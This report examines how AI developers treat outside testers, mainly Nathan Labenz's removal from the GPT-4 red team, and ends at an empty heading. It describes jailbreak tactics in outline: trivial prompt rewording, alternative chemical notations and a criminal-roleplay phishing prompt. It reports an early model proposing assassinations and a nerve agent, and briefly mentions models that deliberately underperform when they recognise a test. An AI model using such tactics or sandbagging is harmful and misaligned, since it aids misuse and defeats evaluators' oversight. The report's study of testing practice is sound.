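# AI developers and the outside testers who criticise their safety work in public

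## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what does the developer control?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the large AI models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing a new model, they try to find out what harm it could do and how to limit that harm. A developer's safety programme is all of this work, including testing, safeguards and the decision to release. Most of it happens inside the company, but since at least 2022 developers have also let outsiders take part, including chemists, lawyers, security specialists, nonprofit research groups and, since the autumn of 2026, teams with desks in the developer's offices. In this report, "testers" means all of these outsiders, as well as those who examine a model uninvited.

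Some testers conclude that the developer's safety work is inadequate, and some of them say so in public. How much they know, what they may say and what they lose by speaking out depend largely on the arrangement they tested under.

### Why developers ask outsiders to attack their models

The best-known arrangement is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can find the fault before someone malicious does. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it more loosely as using people or AI to explore a new system's potential risks in a structured way, and mentions outside experts who tested the image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022.

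Red-teamers test a chatbot mostly by talking to it. They may write a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safety training), rephrase a refused request, or wear down the model's refusals over a long exchange. Specialists can try things that a general tester would not think of. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of alternative notations for chemical compounds, which a chemist might use to keep a safeguard from recognising a dangerous substance.

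The most obvious reason to invite outsiders is this kind of expertise, since no AI company employs specialists in everything its model can discuss. Developers also have reason to distrust their own judgement, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also wants to be accountable to the public for its decisions, but some of the information it holds could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, could help competitors. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and what evidence they can.

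A developer that only wants a chemist's knowledge can get it from a private report. But a developer that wants the public to believe its account of the risks needs an outsider who is free to disagree publicly, and that freedom is much harder to combine with secrecy.

### Individual red-teamers

The red team for GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is a well-documented early case. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team*, an article for the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI had engaged 50 academics and experts to test the model over six months. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it, and most of those Murgia interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. They sent their findings to OpenAI, which used them to retrain the model before launch. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who was looking at cyberattacks on military systems, saw the model's answers become considerably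 safer during the testing. Many members of the team thought the assessment was rigorous, but one, the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz, raised his doubts outside the team.

Red-teamers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information without permission. In 2024, four people who had tested OpenAI's models spoke to Sherwood News for *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, and two asked for anonymity because of their NDAs. Some red-teamers decline payment. One red-teamer who worked on GPT-4o received five or six successive versions of the model over three months.

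When OpenAI invited applications for a standing Red Teaming Network in 2023, it offered pay for each project, asked for as little as five hours a year, and warned that confidentiality could last indefinitely. It also kept the choice of who would test what, and told members not to expect to test every new model. A company with terms like these hardly needs a procedure for offboarding (ending a tester's place in the programme and the access that comes with it), because it can stop offering the tester projects. The tester then loses early access to new models and direct contact with the people who can fix them. The lost pay probably matters less, at $100 an hour for a few days' work.

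### Third-party evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses models or practices under an agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic also names the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, among its outside testers.

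In its November 2025 statement, OpenAI described three forms of work with outsiders, including independent evaluations and methodology reviews. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to test for a dangerous capability, for example in cybersecurity or biology. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's methods and results without repeating the experiment. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. The central question was how dangerous a malicious actor could make the model by training it further, and few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to find out. Reviewers sent recommendations over several weeks, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

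The remaining form is expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks and give structured opinions. For GPT-5, biologists and other experts worked through their own scenarios with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, however harmful. They scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, a term it uses here only for detailed stress tests of safeguards.

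Outside testers can get much more access than customers do. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early versions of the model and versions with fewer safeguards. It also let several organisations read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This may help an evaluator catch a model that underperforms on purpose because it has recognised a test. In return, evaluators sign NDAs and submit their publications to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result.

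METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that METR's income comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions. A developer that fell out with METR could not cut off that income, but it could withhold unreleased models, reasoning traces and internal documents, which donors cannot replace. METR therefore has a strong interest in keeping secrets. Its account of its confidentiality measures (METR, 2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, from public information to information that it restricts even inside the organisation.

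### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer's offices and systems for a set period. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that people with access like an employee's can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This access lets them watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff, none of which is possible for an evaluator who receives only a finished model.

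Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams in October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest, and its task is only to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI began more limited pilots in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the pilots as six weeks of unpaid, on-site work, in which OpenAI must approve each member of staff and any further access.

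Funding is less settled for embedded assessors than for other evaluators. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentioned that relationship alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. If relations went bad, a firm in Accenture's position could lose much more than a testing contract. METR would lose its access to the building and the machines, which gives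 an embedded assessment most of its value.

### Bounty hunters and uninvited researchers

A bug bounty is an offer of money for each fault that meets published conditions. The practice comes from computer security, and AI developers have extended it to dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, a job advertisement, refers to the company's "bio bounty programs". Participants accept the programme's rules, which typically set the permitted targets and the conditions for disclosure, and they test the version of the system that the developer provides. The developer pays only for qualifying finds, which gives participants a stronger incentive than an hourly rate to find working attacks, but no reward for arguing that the company tests its models badly. Participants whom the developer excludes lose the chance of further rewards.

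Anyone can also test a released model without asking the developer. Researchers who do so through an ordinary account get the same access as any other customer, pay for their own use and agree to the standard terms of service. They cannot test early versions or versions without safeguards, but no special contract obliges them to show the developer a draft. However, an honest attempt to extract a dangerous answer can look exactly like misuse, and the developer can close the account or, in principle, take legal action.

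A developer has less control over who tests a model if its weights can be downloaded, because it cannot take back a copy that someone already has. METR labels its reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement", but labels most of its other assessments "Partnership".

### The industry's own account

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessment into three categories by what it does for the developer. "Confirmation" covers checks on the developer's own work, in which outsiders may rerun a test, examine whether the test measures what it should, or review the whole chain of reasoning from the results to the claim that a model is safe. "Robustness" means outsiders apply different methods, including adversarial attacks, to the same question. "Supplementation" means outsiders provide skills or capacity the company lacks, without passing judgment.

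Reviews of a developer's whole safety argument come closest to public criticism. The Forum expects reviewers to look for circular arguments, selective use of favourable data, and absence of evidence treated as evidence of absence. It also wants them to be independent enough to challenge built-in assumptions. The industry, by its own account, therefore invites outsiders to tell a developer that its safety case is weak. But the Forum's list of what makes an assessment effective includes confidentiality agreements and strict data handling, and not a right for the assessor to publish. The Forum concedes that few organisations can do this work, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

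### Flaws in a model and faults in a programme

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, tested GPT-4 and got it to suggest a new nerve agent. The model also found a place to make the compound, using plug-ins that connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. Murgia reported that the findings allowed OpenAI to keep such results out of the public version. White's finding was a flaw report about one model. Another person could check it by repeating the steps, and the developer could respond by fixing the flaw.

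Programme criticism is criticism of how a developer manages safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticising the quality of Anthropic's argument. It had not caught the model doing something dangerous, and it was not claiming in that sentence that the risk was high.

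A developer can often respond to a report of a flaw in a model by retraining the model, and can thank the tester for it. Criticism of the developer's safety programme can't be addressed as quickly, and it reflects on the judgement of the people who run the programme, who often also decide whether to invite the tester back. It also tends to require evidence from inside the company. METR had non-public material from Anthropic for its review, whereas White needed only the model and his knowledge of chemistry.

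The distinction between reporting a flaw and criticising the developer can become less clear over time. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher on the GPT-4 team, found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities that were still present in later versions of the model. A single finding of this kind is a flaw report, but if a tester keeps reporting the same fault and it remains in each new version, they may reasonably begin to ask how the developer handles reports.

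### Who sets the terms

In most of these arrangements, the developer decides who gets access. OpenAI makes what it lists as the main choices in its red-teaming campaigns: the scope of the tests, the members of the team, the versions of the model they may use and the format of their final reports. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful result, and recommends that assessors receive only "the minimum information necessary". Embedded assessment gives assessors wider access, but the developer still grants it. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

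Developers have serious reasons for wanting this control. Giving a stranger a model without safeguards is dangerous, and a jailbreak that becomes public before the developer has fixed it can help the people the test was meant to stop. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, since a handful of companies compete closely. But the same control lets a developer choose a lenient assessor or deny a critical one access to the next model, and an outsider would find it hard to tell such a decision from ordinary caution.

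The law did little to limit that discretion in the period these cases cover. Sherwood News found in 2024 that no US federal law governed red-teaming. In the autumn of 2026, leading developers signed an accord at the White House that committed them to independent external auditors. The oversight remained voluntary, as Tom's Guide pointed out, and the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders could see. Anyone with an account can examine a model once it is on sale. Before then, when a finding could still delay the release, outside testers usually need the developer's permission to see it.

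## What happened when a GPT-4 tester took his doubts outside the team?

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz from the GPT-4 red team after learning that he had privately discussed the unreleased model with people outside the company. Labenz made his removal public in November 2023, on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, and in an essay for its newsletter, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* On 27 November he discussed it again with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which also replayed an hour of his original episode.

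No public statement by OpenAI about the removal has come to light, so most of the details come from Labenz. He quoted OpenAI's staff from memory, often loosely, and admitted that going over one crucial conversation so many times might have distorted his memory of it. Others have supported parts of the background, including Steven Adler, a former employee who led OpenAI's work on deploying GPT-4.

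### Two months with an unreleased model

Labenz founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video advertisements. Waymark was a paying customer of OpenAI and had a reputation there for useful feedback, so in late August 2022 OpenAI gave it a preview of a new model under a code name. Labenz, who had recently handed over the job of chief executive to work on AI full-time, began testing that night. He described re-enacting his past visits to a doctor, a dentist and a lawyer, and getting advice about as good as he had paid for, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, recorded about two weeks after GPT-4's launch in March 2023.

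When an OpenAI employee asked the tester whether the model might be useful in knowledge work, he replied that he already preferred it to going to the doctor. He came away thinking that OpenAI didn't understand what it had built. Adler offered a more ordinary explanation in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The staff had first used GPT-4 as a base model, before it was trained to follow instructions. Base models are so awkward to use that some staff wondered whether making models bigger had stopped improving them.

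Labenz asked if there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI added him to the red team's Slack channel. He tested GPT-4 for about two months, unpaid, at some 80 hours a week. That comes to more than 600 hours, far more than the testers in Murgia's report put in.

Labenz had a low opinion of the project. By his count, about half of its roughly 30 participants were engaged, and most had little skill in writing prompts. Prompting skill mattered more in 2022 than it does now, because models then often did much worse if the prompt left them no room to reason step by step. When one tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, Labenz was sure the tester was using the model badly. He answered such reports with prompts that worked better, and for a while he wrote about half the posts in the channel. He said OpenAI's staff gave little direction or feedback and told the testers not to run benchmarks,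 the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Labenz "kind of skirted that rule" by trying benchmark questions one at a time, by hand.

Labenz's complaints about poor guidance and communication are credible, since he was in the channel every day, but they are weaker evidence about everything OpenAI was doing to test the model. He saw one channel for two months, early on, and judged other people's effort against his own, which was extraordinary. Murgia found a larger team than he had described, and many of its members thought better of the assessment than he did. He also saw little of the other outside testing. He worked briefly with the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew, and said that its specialists had done better work than he had. He later learned that researchers at Microsoft were studying GPT-4 in depth, and wrote that had he known, he probably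 wouldn't have worked nearly as hard.

### The version that was supposed to refuse

The first version of the model refused nothing. As Labenz understood it, OpenAI had trained it on people's ratings of its answers, which measured only whether an answer satisfied the request. It would discuss how to kill as many people as possible. When Labenz posed as someone desperate to slow down AI progress, the model eventually proposed assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. This shocked him, but OpenAI had not yet tried to make that version safe, so its behaviour is weak evidence of the quality of the company's safeguards.

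A later version, with "-safety" in its name, worried Labenz more. OpenAI told the testers to expect it to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. It refused the bare question about killing people, but answered once he made a trivial change to the prompt, using a well-known trick. Every similar trick he tried also worked. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff first checked that he was using the right model and then told him they couldn't reproduce the failure, though he had plenty of screenshots. Adler has since supported him on the technical point, calling the refusals in the early GPT-4 "very brittle".

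In his report, Labenz supported the release of GPT-4. He expected it to do far more good than harm, and he thought even the version without safeguards was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. But he told OpenAI that it was nowhere near having the model under control, and that nothing he had seen on the red team suggested it was on track to achieve that. He warned that without advances in safety, the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

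The failure of the "-safety" version was a flaw in one model, and OpenAI still had months to fix it. The warning about the next generation was programme criticism, and to support it Labenz needed to know what OpenAI planned to do. He asked whether the company had set conditions that GPT-4 must meet before release, and what it would do if later, more powerful models still couldn't be controlled. He said he wasn't asking about training methods or the size of the model. The staff assured him that they would not launch GPT-4 soon, or in its current form, and that they had a plan for its successors. They would not describe the plan, and told him it was outside the project's scope.

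A tester doesn't need a company's release plans to find flaws in its model, and those plans are commercially sensitive. Labenz accepted in his March 2023 account that OpenAI had good reason for much of its secrecy. Still, OpenAI's staff could have told him whether release conditions existed without revealing what they were, and a yes might have reassured him. He told them that they were putting him in "an uncomfortable position" and that he felt obliged to tell someone outside the team. As he remembers it, they neither forbade nor encouraged this, and told him, more or less, that he had to do what he had to do.

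### From the friends to the board, and out

Labenz first consulted a few friends in AI safety research. They had heard rumours about GPT-4, but his was the first credible summary of its abilities they had received. He told them that GPT-4 seemed safe enough but that its successor might not be. They advised him to stay inside the chain of command and speak to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, which included people who cared seriously about AI safety. They put him in touch with one board member, whom he has never named.

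Labenz had expected a conversation between near equals. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but had not used it. She told him she was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Labenz had been using the model for two months. He urged her to try it herself and to look into why its abilities seemed to be growing so much faster than OpenAI's control over it. She thanked him and promised to do so.

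Soon afterwards, the managers of the red team asked him to join a video call. They told him they had heard he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI" and were offboarding him. He protested that he had consulted a few trusted people and had not gone to the media or posted anything online, but they did not change their decision.

Labenz later worked out that another red-teamer, whom he had also consulted, had reported him. He believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more of them. By his account, the red-teamer told OpenAI that Labenz was *considering* some kind of escalation, so the warning may have come before he met the board member, even though the call came after the meeting.

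The board member, meanwhile, had asked the OpenAI team whether she should believe Labenz. According to him, they told her that he was not to be trusted. She then wrote to thank him for his feedback, adding that she had learned of his "indiscretions" (he is certain of the word) and would now pursue the matter internally. She said she would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely, but he heard nothing more about what she found. Her exchange with the team probably damaged his attempt to raise the alarm more than anything else that happened to him. His time on the project was nearly over anyway, but she had consulted the people he was criticising, and he had no chance to answer what they told her.

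Labenz's account of an OpenAI director who had not tried GPT-4 fits claims made by Helen Toner, a former director. Fortune (2024) reported her allegations that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had withheld information from the board for years and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. In SCMP's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, a Bloomberg report, she also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Toner was a party to the dispute over Altman's dismissal, and her allegations concern the board in general, so they make Labenz's account of the meeting more plausible but do not confirm it. Labenz thought Altman should have made clear how much attention GPT-4 needed, but he also blamed the director for not bothering to try it.

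### Why he waited a year

After his removal, Labenz thought about going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but he decided to wait. He was tired, he had neglected the rest of his life for two months, and the board member had said she was looking into his concerns. He also reasoned that he could tell the story later.

Labenz talked about the red team at length on his podcast in March 2023, including the model's willingness to plan violence and OpenAI's refusal to discuss its safety plans. He talked about it again that May in Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution* (2023). In March, though, he left out how his own part had ended. He told his listeners, "Eventually the program wound down", which would have led them to assume that he had stayed until the end. This omission is a reason to treat his accounts with some care, though it fits his later explanation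 that telling the full story in any form would have felt like an attack on OpenAI.

Labenz had also been keeping one flaw from the public. During the red-teaming, he had given the early GPT-4 a prompt for spear-phishing, a fraud in which the attacker deceives a chosen person into giving up private information. The prompt stated outright that the model was playing a criminal, and the model complied, as did the version OpenAI launched and the updates after it. Labenz retried the prompt at each update and emailed the result to OpenAI, which thanked him each time. In November 2023, a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, finally refused the prompt, but a subtler request still worked.

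Labenz gave two reasons for not publishing the phishing flaw sooner. He didn't want to advertise a criminal use, and he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. The company still featured Waymark on its website, which his colleagues were proud of, and after what he called "a little bit of tit for tat" he didn't want any more of it. He was speaking only about the flaw, but the same worry very likely contributed to his silence about the removal too.

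By then he also thought much better of OpenAI. His opinion began to change within weeks of his removal, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one he had tested. Labenz took this as a sign that the company was trying out its safeguards where mistakes would do less harm. Adler similarly says that OpenAI did not think its preparation or safeguards were ready for GPT-4. People were finding jailbreaks for ChatGPT on the first day, but when Labenz ran his old red-team prompts on it, it resisted them far better than the "-safety" version had. OpenAI then held GPT-4 back until March 2023, about six months after he had first used it.

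Other things impressed Labenz over the following months. Altman said publicly that AI could mean "lights out for all of us". In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which would use 20% of the company's computing power to work on controlling much more capable systems. OpenAI also helped found the Frontier Model Forum and joined White House commitments that included independent audits of models' behaviour, which Labenz had argued for in his red-team report. He told Wiblin that things had always been better than they had looked from inside the red team, and that OpenAI's effort was at least not negligent, though he didn't know if it would be adequate.

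Some of this is better evidence than the rest. Labenz could check for himself that ChatGPT's refusals were stronger, and OpenAI did delay GPT-4. The new team and the commitments were promises, and in November 2023 it was too early to say whether the company would keep them. The phishing prompt showed that a serious problem reported by the red team could go unfixed for a year. Labenz believed both that OpenAI had earned a good deal of his trust and that it "never really did get GPT-4 under control".

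The board's dismissal of Altman on 17 November 2023 finally prompted Labenz to speak publicly. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and Labenz thought that his experience might help people understand what it meant. He also thought that OpenAI would not take his story as an attack while everyone was trying to make sense of events. He doubted that his own complaint had caused the dismissal and suggested that it had at most planted a seed. Wiblin cautioned listeners that almost everyone involved denied that the dispute was about a specific disagreement over safety.

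### Did OpenAI have a case?

OpenAI's managers gave Labenz one serious reason, that he had talked to outsiders. GPT-4 was months from release and well ahead of anything the public had seen. Labenz had thought within hours that it threatened Google's search business. Any competitor would have benefited from knowing how good it was, and he gave an informed summary to several people, some of whom he described as influential in the field. He trusted them, but OpenAI had no say in whom he told and could not know who else would hear.

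There was also a safety argument for secrecy, which apparently motivated the red-teamer who reported Labenz. Adler recalled a deep division inside OpenAI between people who worried mainly about what someone could do with GPT-4 and people who worried that its appearance would start a race. The company commissioned a panel of skilled forecasters to predict how different ways of launching the model would affect the public's reaction. To someone in the second group, Labenz's conversations were a small safety failure. Labenz disagreed with this reasoning, and nothing suggests that the managers used it when they removed him, but it was a respectable view within the company.

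The managers also needed to trust their testers. They had given a small group of outsiders a model that would help plan a murder, and they relied on the group to follow instructions. Labenz had already found a way around the rule on benchmarks. If a company can't count on its testers' discretion, it will probably give the next group less access.

The case for removing Labenz is weakest on his conversation with the board member. She was effectively part of OpenAI, since her job was to oversee it, and a company can hardly claim confidentiality against its own directors. If Labenz had spoken only to her, removing him would have been indefensible. But he had spoken to his friends first, and the call came so soon after the meeting that it is impossible to tell from his account which conversation the managers were reacting to. It would help to know exactly what he had promised, but Labenz did not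 set out the terms he had accepted.

He defended himself by saying that OpenAI had left him no other way. He had asked his questions through the proper channel and learned nothing, and he said he "couldn't talk to anyone". He was partly right, because OpenAI had evidently not told the testers whom to approach if they lost confidence in the people running the project, and nobody offered him a name when he announced that he would have to go higher.

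But he did have some ways to raise his concerns inside OpenAI. In his March 2023 account he mentioned sending reports to "some broader leadership at OpenAI" as well as to his usual contacts, so his concerns had gone beyond the red team's managers. He also reached the board. He needed friends to suggest this and introduce him, which is a poor way for a company to learn of a safety concern, but he could have asked them how to contact a director without describing GPT-4's abilities. He could also have asked the managers for an introduction. They might well have refused, which would have made his case for going around them much stronger.

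OpenAI was therefore entitled to object to the conversations with the friends. Removing him was still harsh, because he had warned staff that he might tell someone and they had not told him to stop. A manager could have reminded him of the rules and arranged the meeting with the board. If Labenz's account is correct, telling a director that Labenz was untrustworthy is harder to defend, because his discretion had no bearing on whether the "-safety" version worked. Labenz concluded that testers should write protections into their agreements, and that governments should stop developers from cutting off red teams for reporting concerns.

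### Contact after the removal

Labenz said that his conversations with OpenAI became significantly better after it removed him, partly because the staff saw that he wasn't trying to harm the company or make himself famous. He wrote to congratulate them on ChatGPT's safeguards, and they replied that there was "a lot more in store". In a later email he advised them to tell red-teamers more. He argued that showing people alarming behaviour without telling them anything about the plan to fix it would radicalise some of them, and that the next one might do something worse than consult a few friends. OpenAI acknowledged the point and said it had learned a lot from the first attempt and would do some things differently.

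He went on reporting flaws as an ordinary customer. In the week after GPT-4's launch, he sent OpenAI several weaknesses and kept the details from his podcast listeners so that the company could fix the flaws first. When he pointed out weaknesses in a version of GPT-3.5 the day after its release, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman sent him a direct message. He also interviewed the company's head of developer relations on his podcast. When OpenAI gave grants for projects on democratic input into AI, he volunteered as an adviser, and the company matched him with one of the recipients.

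There is no known record of OpenAI giving him early access to another unreleased model after this. In 2025, introducing his interview with Adler, he said he had watched OpenAI closely but had never worked directly with anyone on its leadership team.

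## How have developers responded to other testers who went public?

Labenz lost his place as a tester over private conversations and told the public a year later. Other testers published first, and developers have responded by correcting the fault, disputing the finding, closing access to a model, suspending an account, threatening legal action, or continuing to work with the critic. Some developers have done two of these at once.

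There are few documented cases, and they are not a fair sample. A well-known artist banned by a company can tell the press, but a company that stops inviting a red-teamer leaves no record, and the red-teamer may never learn why. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, mentions a "silent exit option", and a company that left silently would not appear in a list of disputes either. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how developers treat critics with an audience than of how often they drop a tester.

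### The artists who opened Sora to the public

OpenAI first showed Sora, its video-generating model, in February 2024, and gave several hundred artists free access before releasing it. On 26 November some of them set up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could make videos with Sora. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were testing the model unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They thought OpenAI wanted them mainly for publicity. They did not object to AI as a tool for artists.

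After about three hours, OpenAI temporarily shut off early access to Sora for all the artists. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said participation was voluntary and nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool. The company also said its only requests were that artists use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development.

OpenAI's action was proportionate to what the protesters did. Labenz had described an unreleased model to a few people, but the artists let strangers use one while OpenAI was still working on its safeguards. Almost any developer would have closed that page. It is less clear why artists who took no part in the protest should have lost access too, though OpenAI may not have known at first whose access the page was using. OpenAI's answer to the letter was weaker. It said the work was voluntary, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have paid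 for it, and it doesn't address the complaint about approval. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers on 9 December.

### Suspended accounts

Midjourney's treatment of Reid Southen is much harder to defend. Southen, a concept artist in the film industry, tested a new version of Midjourney's image generator in December 2023 and found that it would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. He posted some of the results on X, and Midjourney banned him. He opened more accounts to finish the tests, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding his subscriptions. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later described the tests and bans in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which *IEEE Spectrum* published in January 2024.

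*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites the article as evidence that companies have suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Southen is one of its 23 authors, so the paper does not independently confirm his story.

If Midjourney gave Southen no reason for banning him, we can only infer one. A company that wants to prevent copyright infringement has good grounds to stop a customer who keeps asking for pictures of famous characters, and someone who opens new accounts after a ban is plainly evading it. But some of the prompts in the article named no film or character, and Midjourney's system produced protected characters anyway. Midjourney could also see from Southen's posts that he was publishing the images as evidence of a fault. According to him and Marcus, the company then added a clause to its terms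 that threatened legal action or a permanent ban against users who tried to infringe intellectual property, but a clause added after the first ban can't justify that ban. Banning Southen didn't solve the problem either, since Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over the same kind of copying in June 2025.

Meta's best-known case concerns its advertising, not an AI model. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran a browser extension that volunteers used to record the political adverts they saw on Facebook. The company warned the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It argued that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required it to act. Privacy was a serious concern, and the researchers had ample warning. But an official at the Commission wrote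 to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research, so closing the accounts was the company's choice and not the legal duty it had claimed.

In May 2024, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator released a customised ChatGPT that answered requests the ordinary version refused, and offered it to other users through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI removed it within hours for violating its policies. This was reasonable, because Pliny had gone beyond reporting a weakness and was distributing a working way around the safeguards. Pliny continued to publish jailbreaks of later models. By contrast, Anthropic hired Alex Albert, a student who ran a website collecting jailbreaks in early 2023, later that year.

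Other jailbreakers have posted about bans, but their posts seldom show which rule the company applied or whether it later restored the account. Developers' need to guard against misuse and copied jailbreaks doesn't explain why a suspended researcher should have nobody to appeal to. Longpre and colleagues reported that leading companies' terms forbade independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws, so an honest tester could break the rules just by doing the work. They also had the impression that researchers who knew OpenAI employees got into the company's access programmes more easily. Such observations came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which are better evidence of what researchers fear than of how often companies suspend them. Their main proposal was a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

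### Legal threats

Midjourney's new clause threatened all its users, and there is no sign that the company sued Southen. In two disputes that did reach court, companies used their terms of service against people who examined their products.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. Its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In a February 2024 filing, OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. It said the results were highly anomalous and had taken tens of thousands of attempts to get, and that the prompts broke its terms of use. It also said it was working to fix the bug that had caused the results. The newspaper replied that it had merely used the product to look for evidence.

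The Times was suing OpenAI, so thanks were unlikely. If the figure for the number of attempts is right, it matters a good deal, because an ordinary reader would very rarely get a whole article out of ChatGPT by accident. But even one long passage reproduced word for word is evidence that the model had memorised it, however many attempts it took. OpenAI had a fair objection to one use of the finding, but it treated the test itself as misconduct while promising to fix the fault the test had found.

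The other dispute involved X, the social network that later became part of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the platform. X complained that the Center had collected posts in breach of its terms, and sought damages for the advertisers it had lost. The judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the Center for its speech. X appealed. The damages it sought fit the judge's conclusion, since the advertisers had left over what the Center published, though companies do have good reason to restrict automated collection of their users' data. The case is weak evidence of how xAI treats people who test its models, because it concerned a social network that xAI did not yet own.

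### Disputed findings

A developer can reply that the outsider is wrong. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated the safety frameworks in which AI companies publish their plans for managing serious risks. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for anything it did not mention to 100% for exemplary measures. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in the previous round nine months earlier. DeepMind said that it was committed to developing AI safely and that the rating did not take all of its safety efforts into account.

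DeepMind was probably right that the score missed some of its safety work, because SaferAI assessed only public documents and a company may do useful work that it has not written down. This is a good objection to treating the score as a measure of how safe DeepMind is, but it doesn't rebut the finding that DeepMind's published plans had gaps. DeepMind could have answered that finding more directly by publishing the missing material. SaferAI also had no special access for DeepMind to withdraw, which may be why disputes over ratings stay fairly civil.

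Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much fuller answer in the autumn of 2026 to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had not tested Anthropic's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the answer and, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praised Amodei for replying at length. Calvin had complained, among other things, about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents of Claude hacking people, and which it later walked back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. He defended its weaker commitment to pausing development as necessary flexibility, and said he disagreed with the main point of Calvin's post. He also thought something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism almost every day.

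### Corrections

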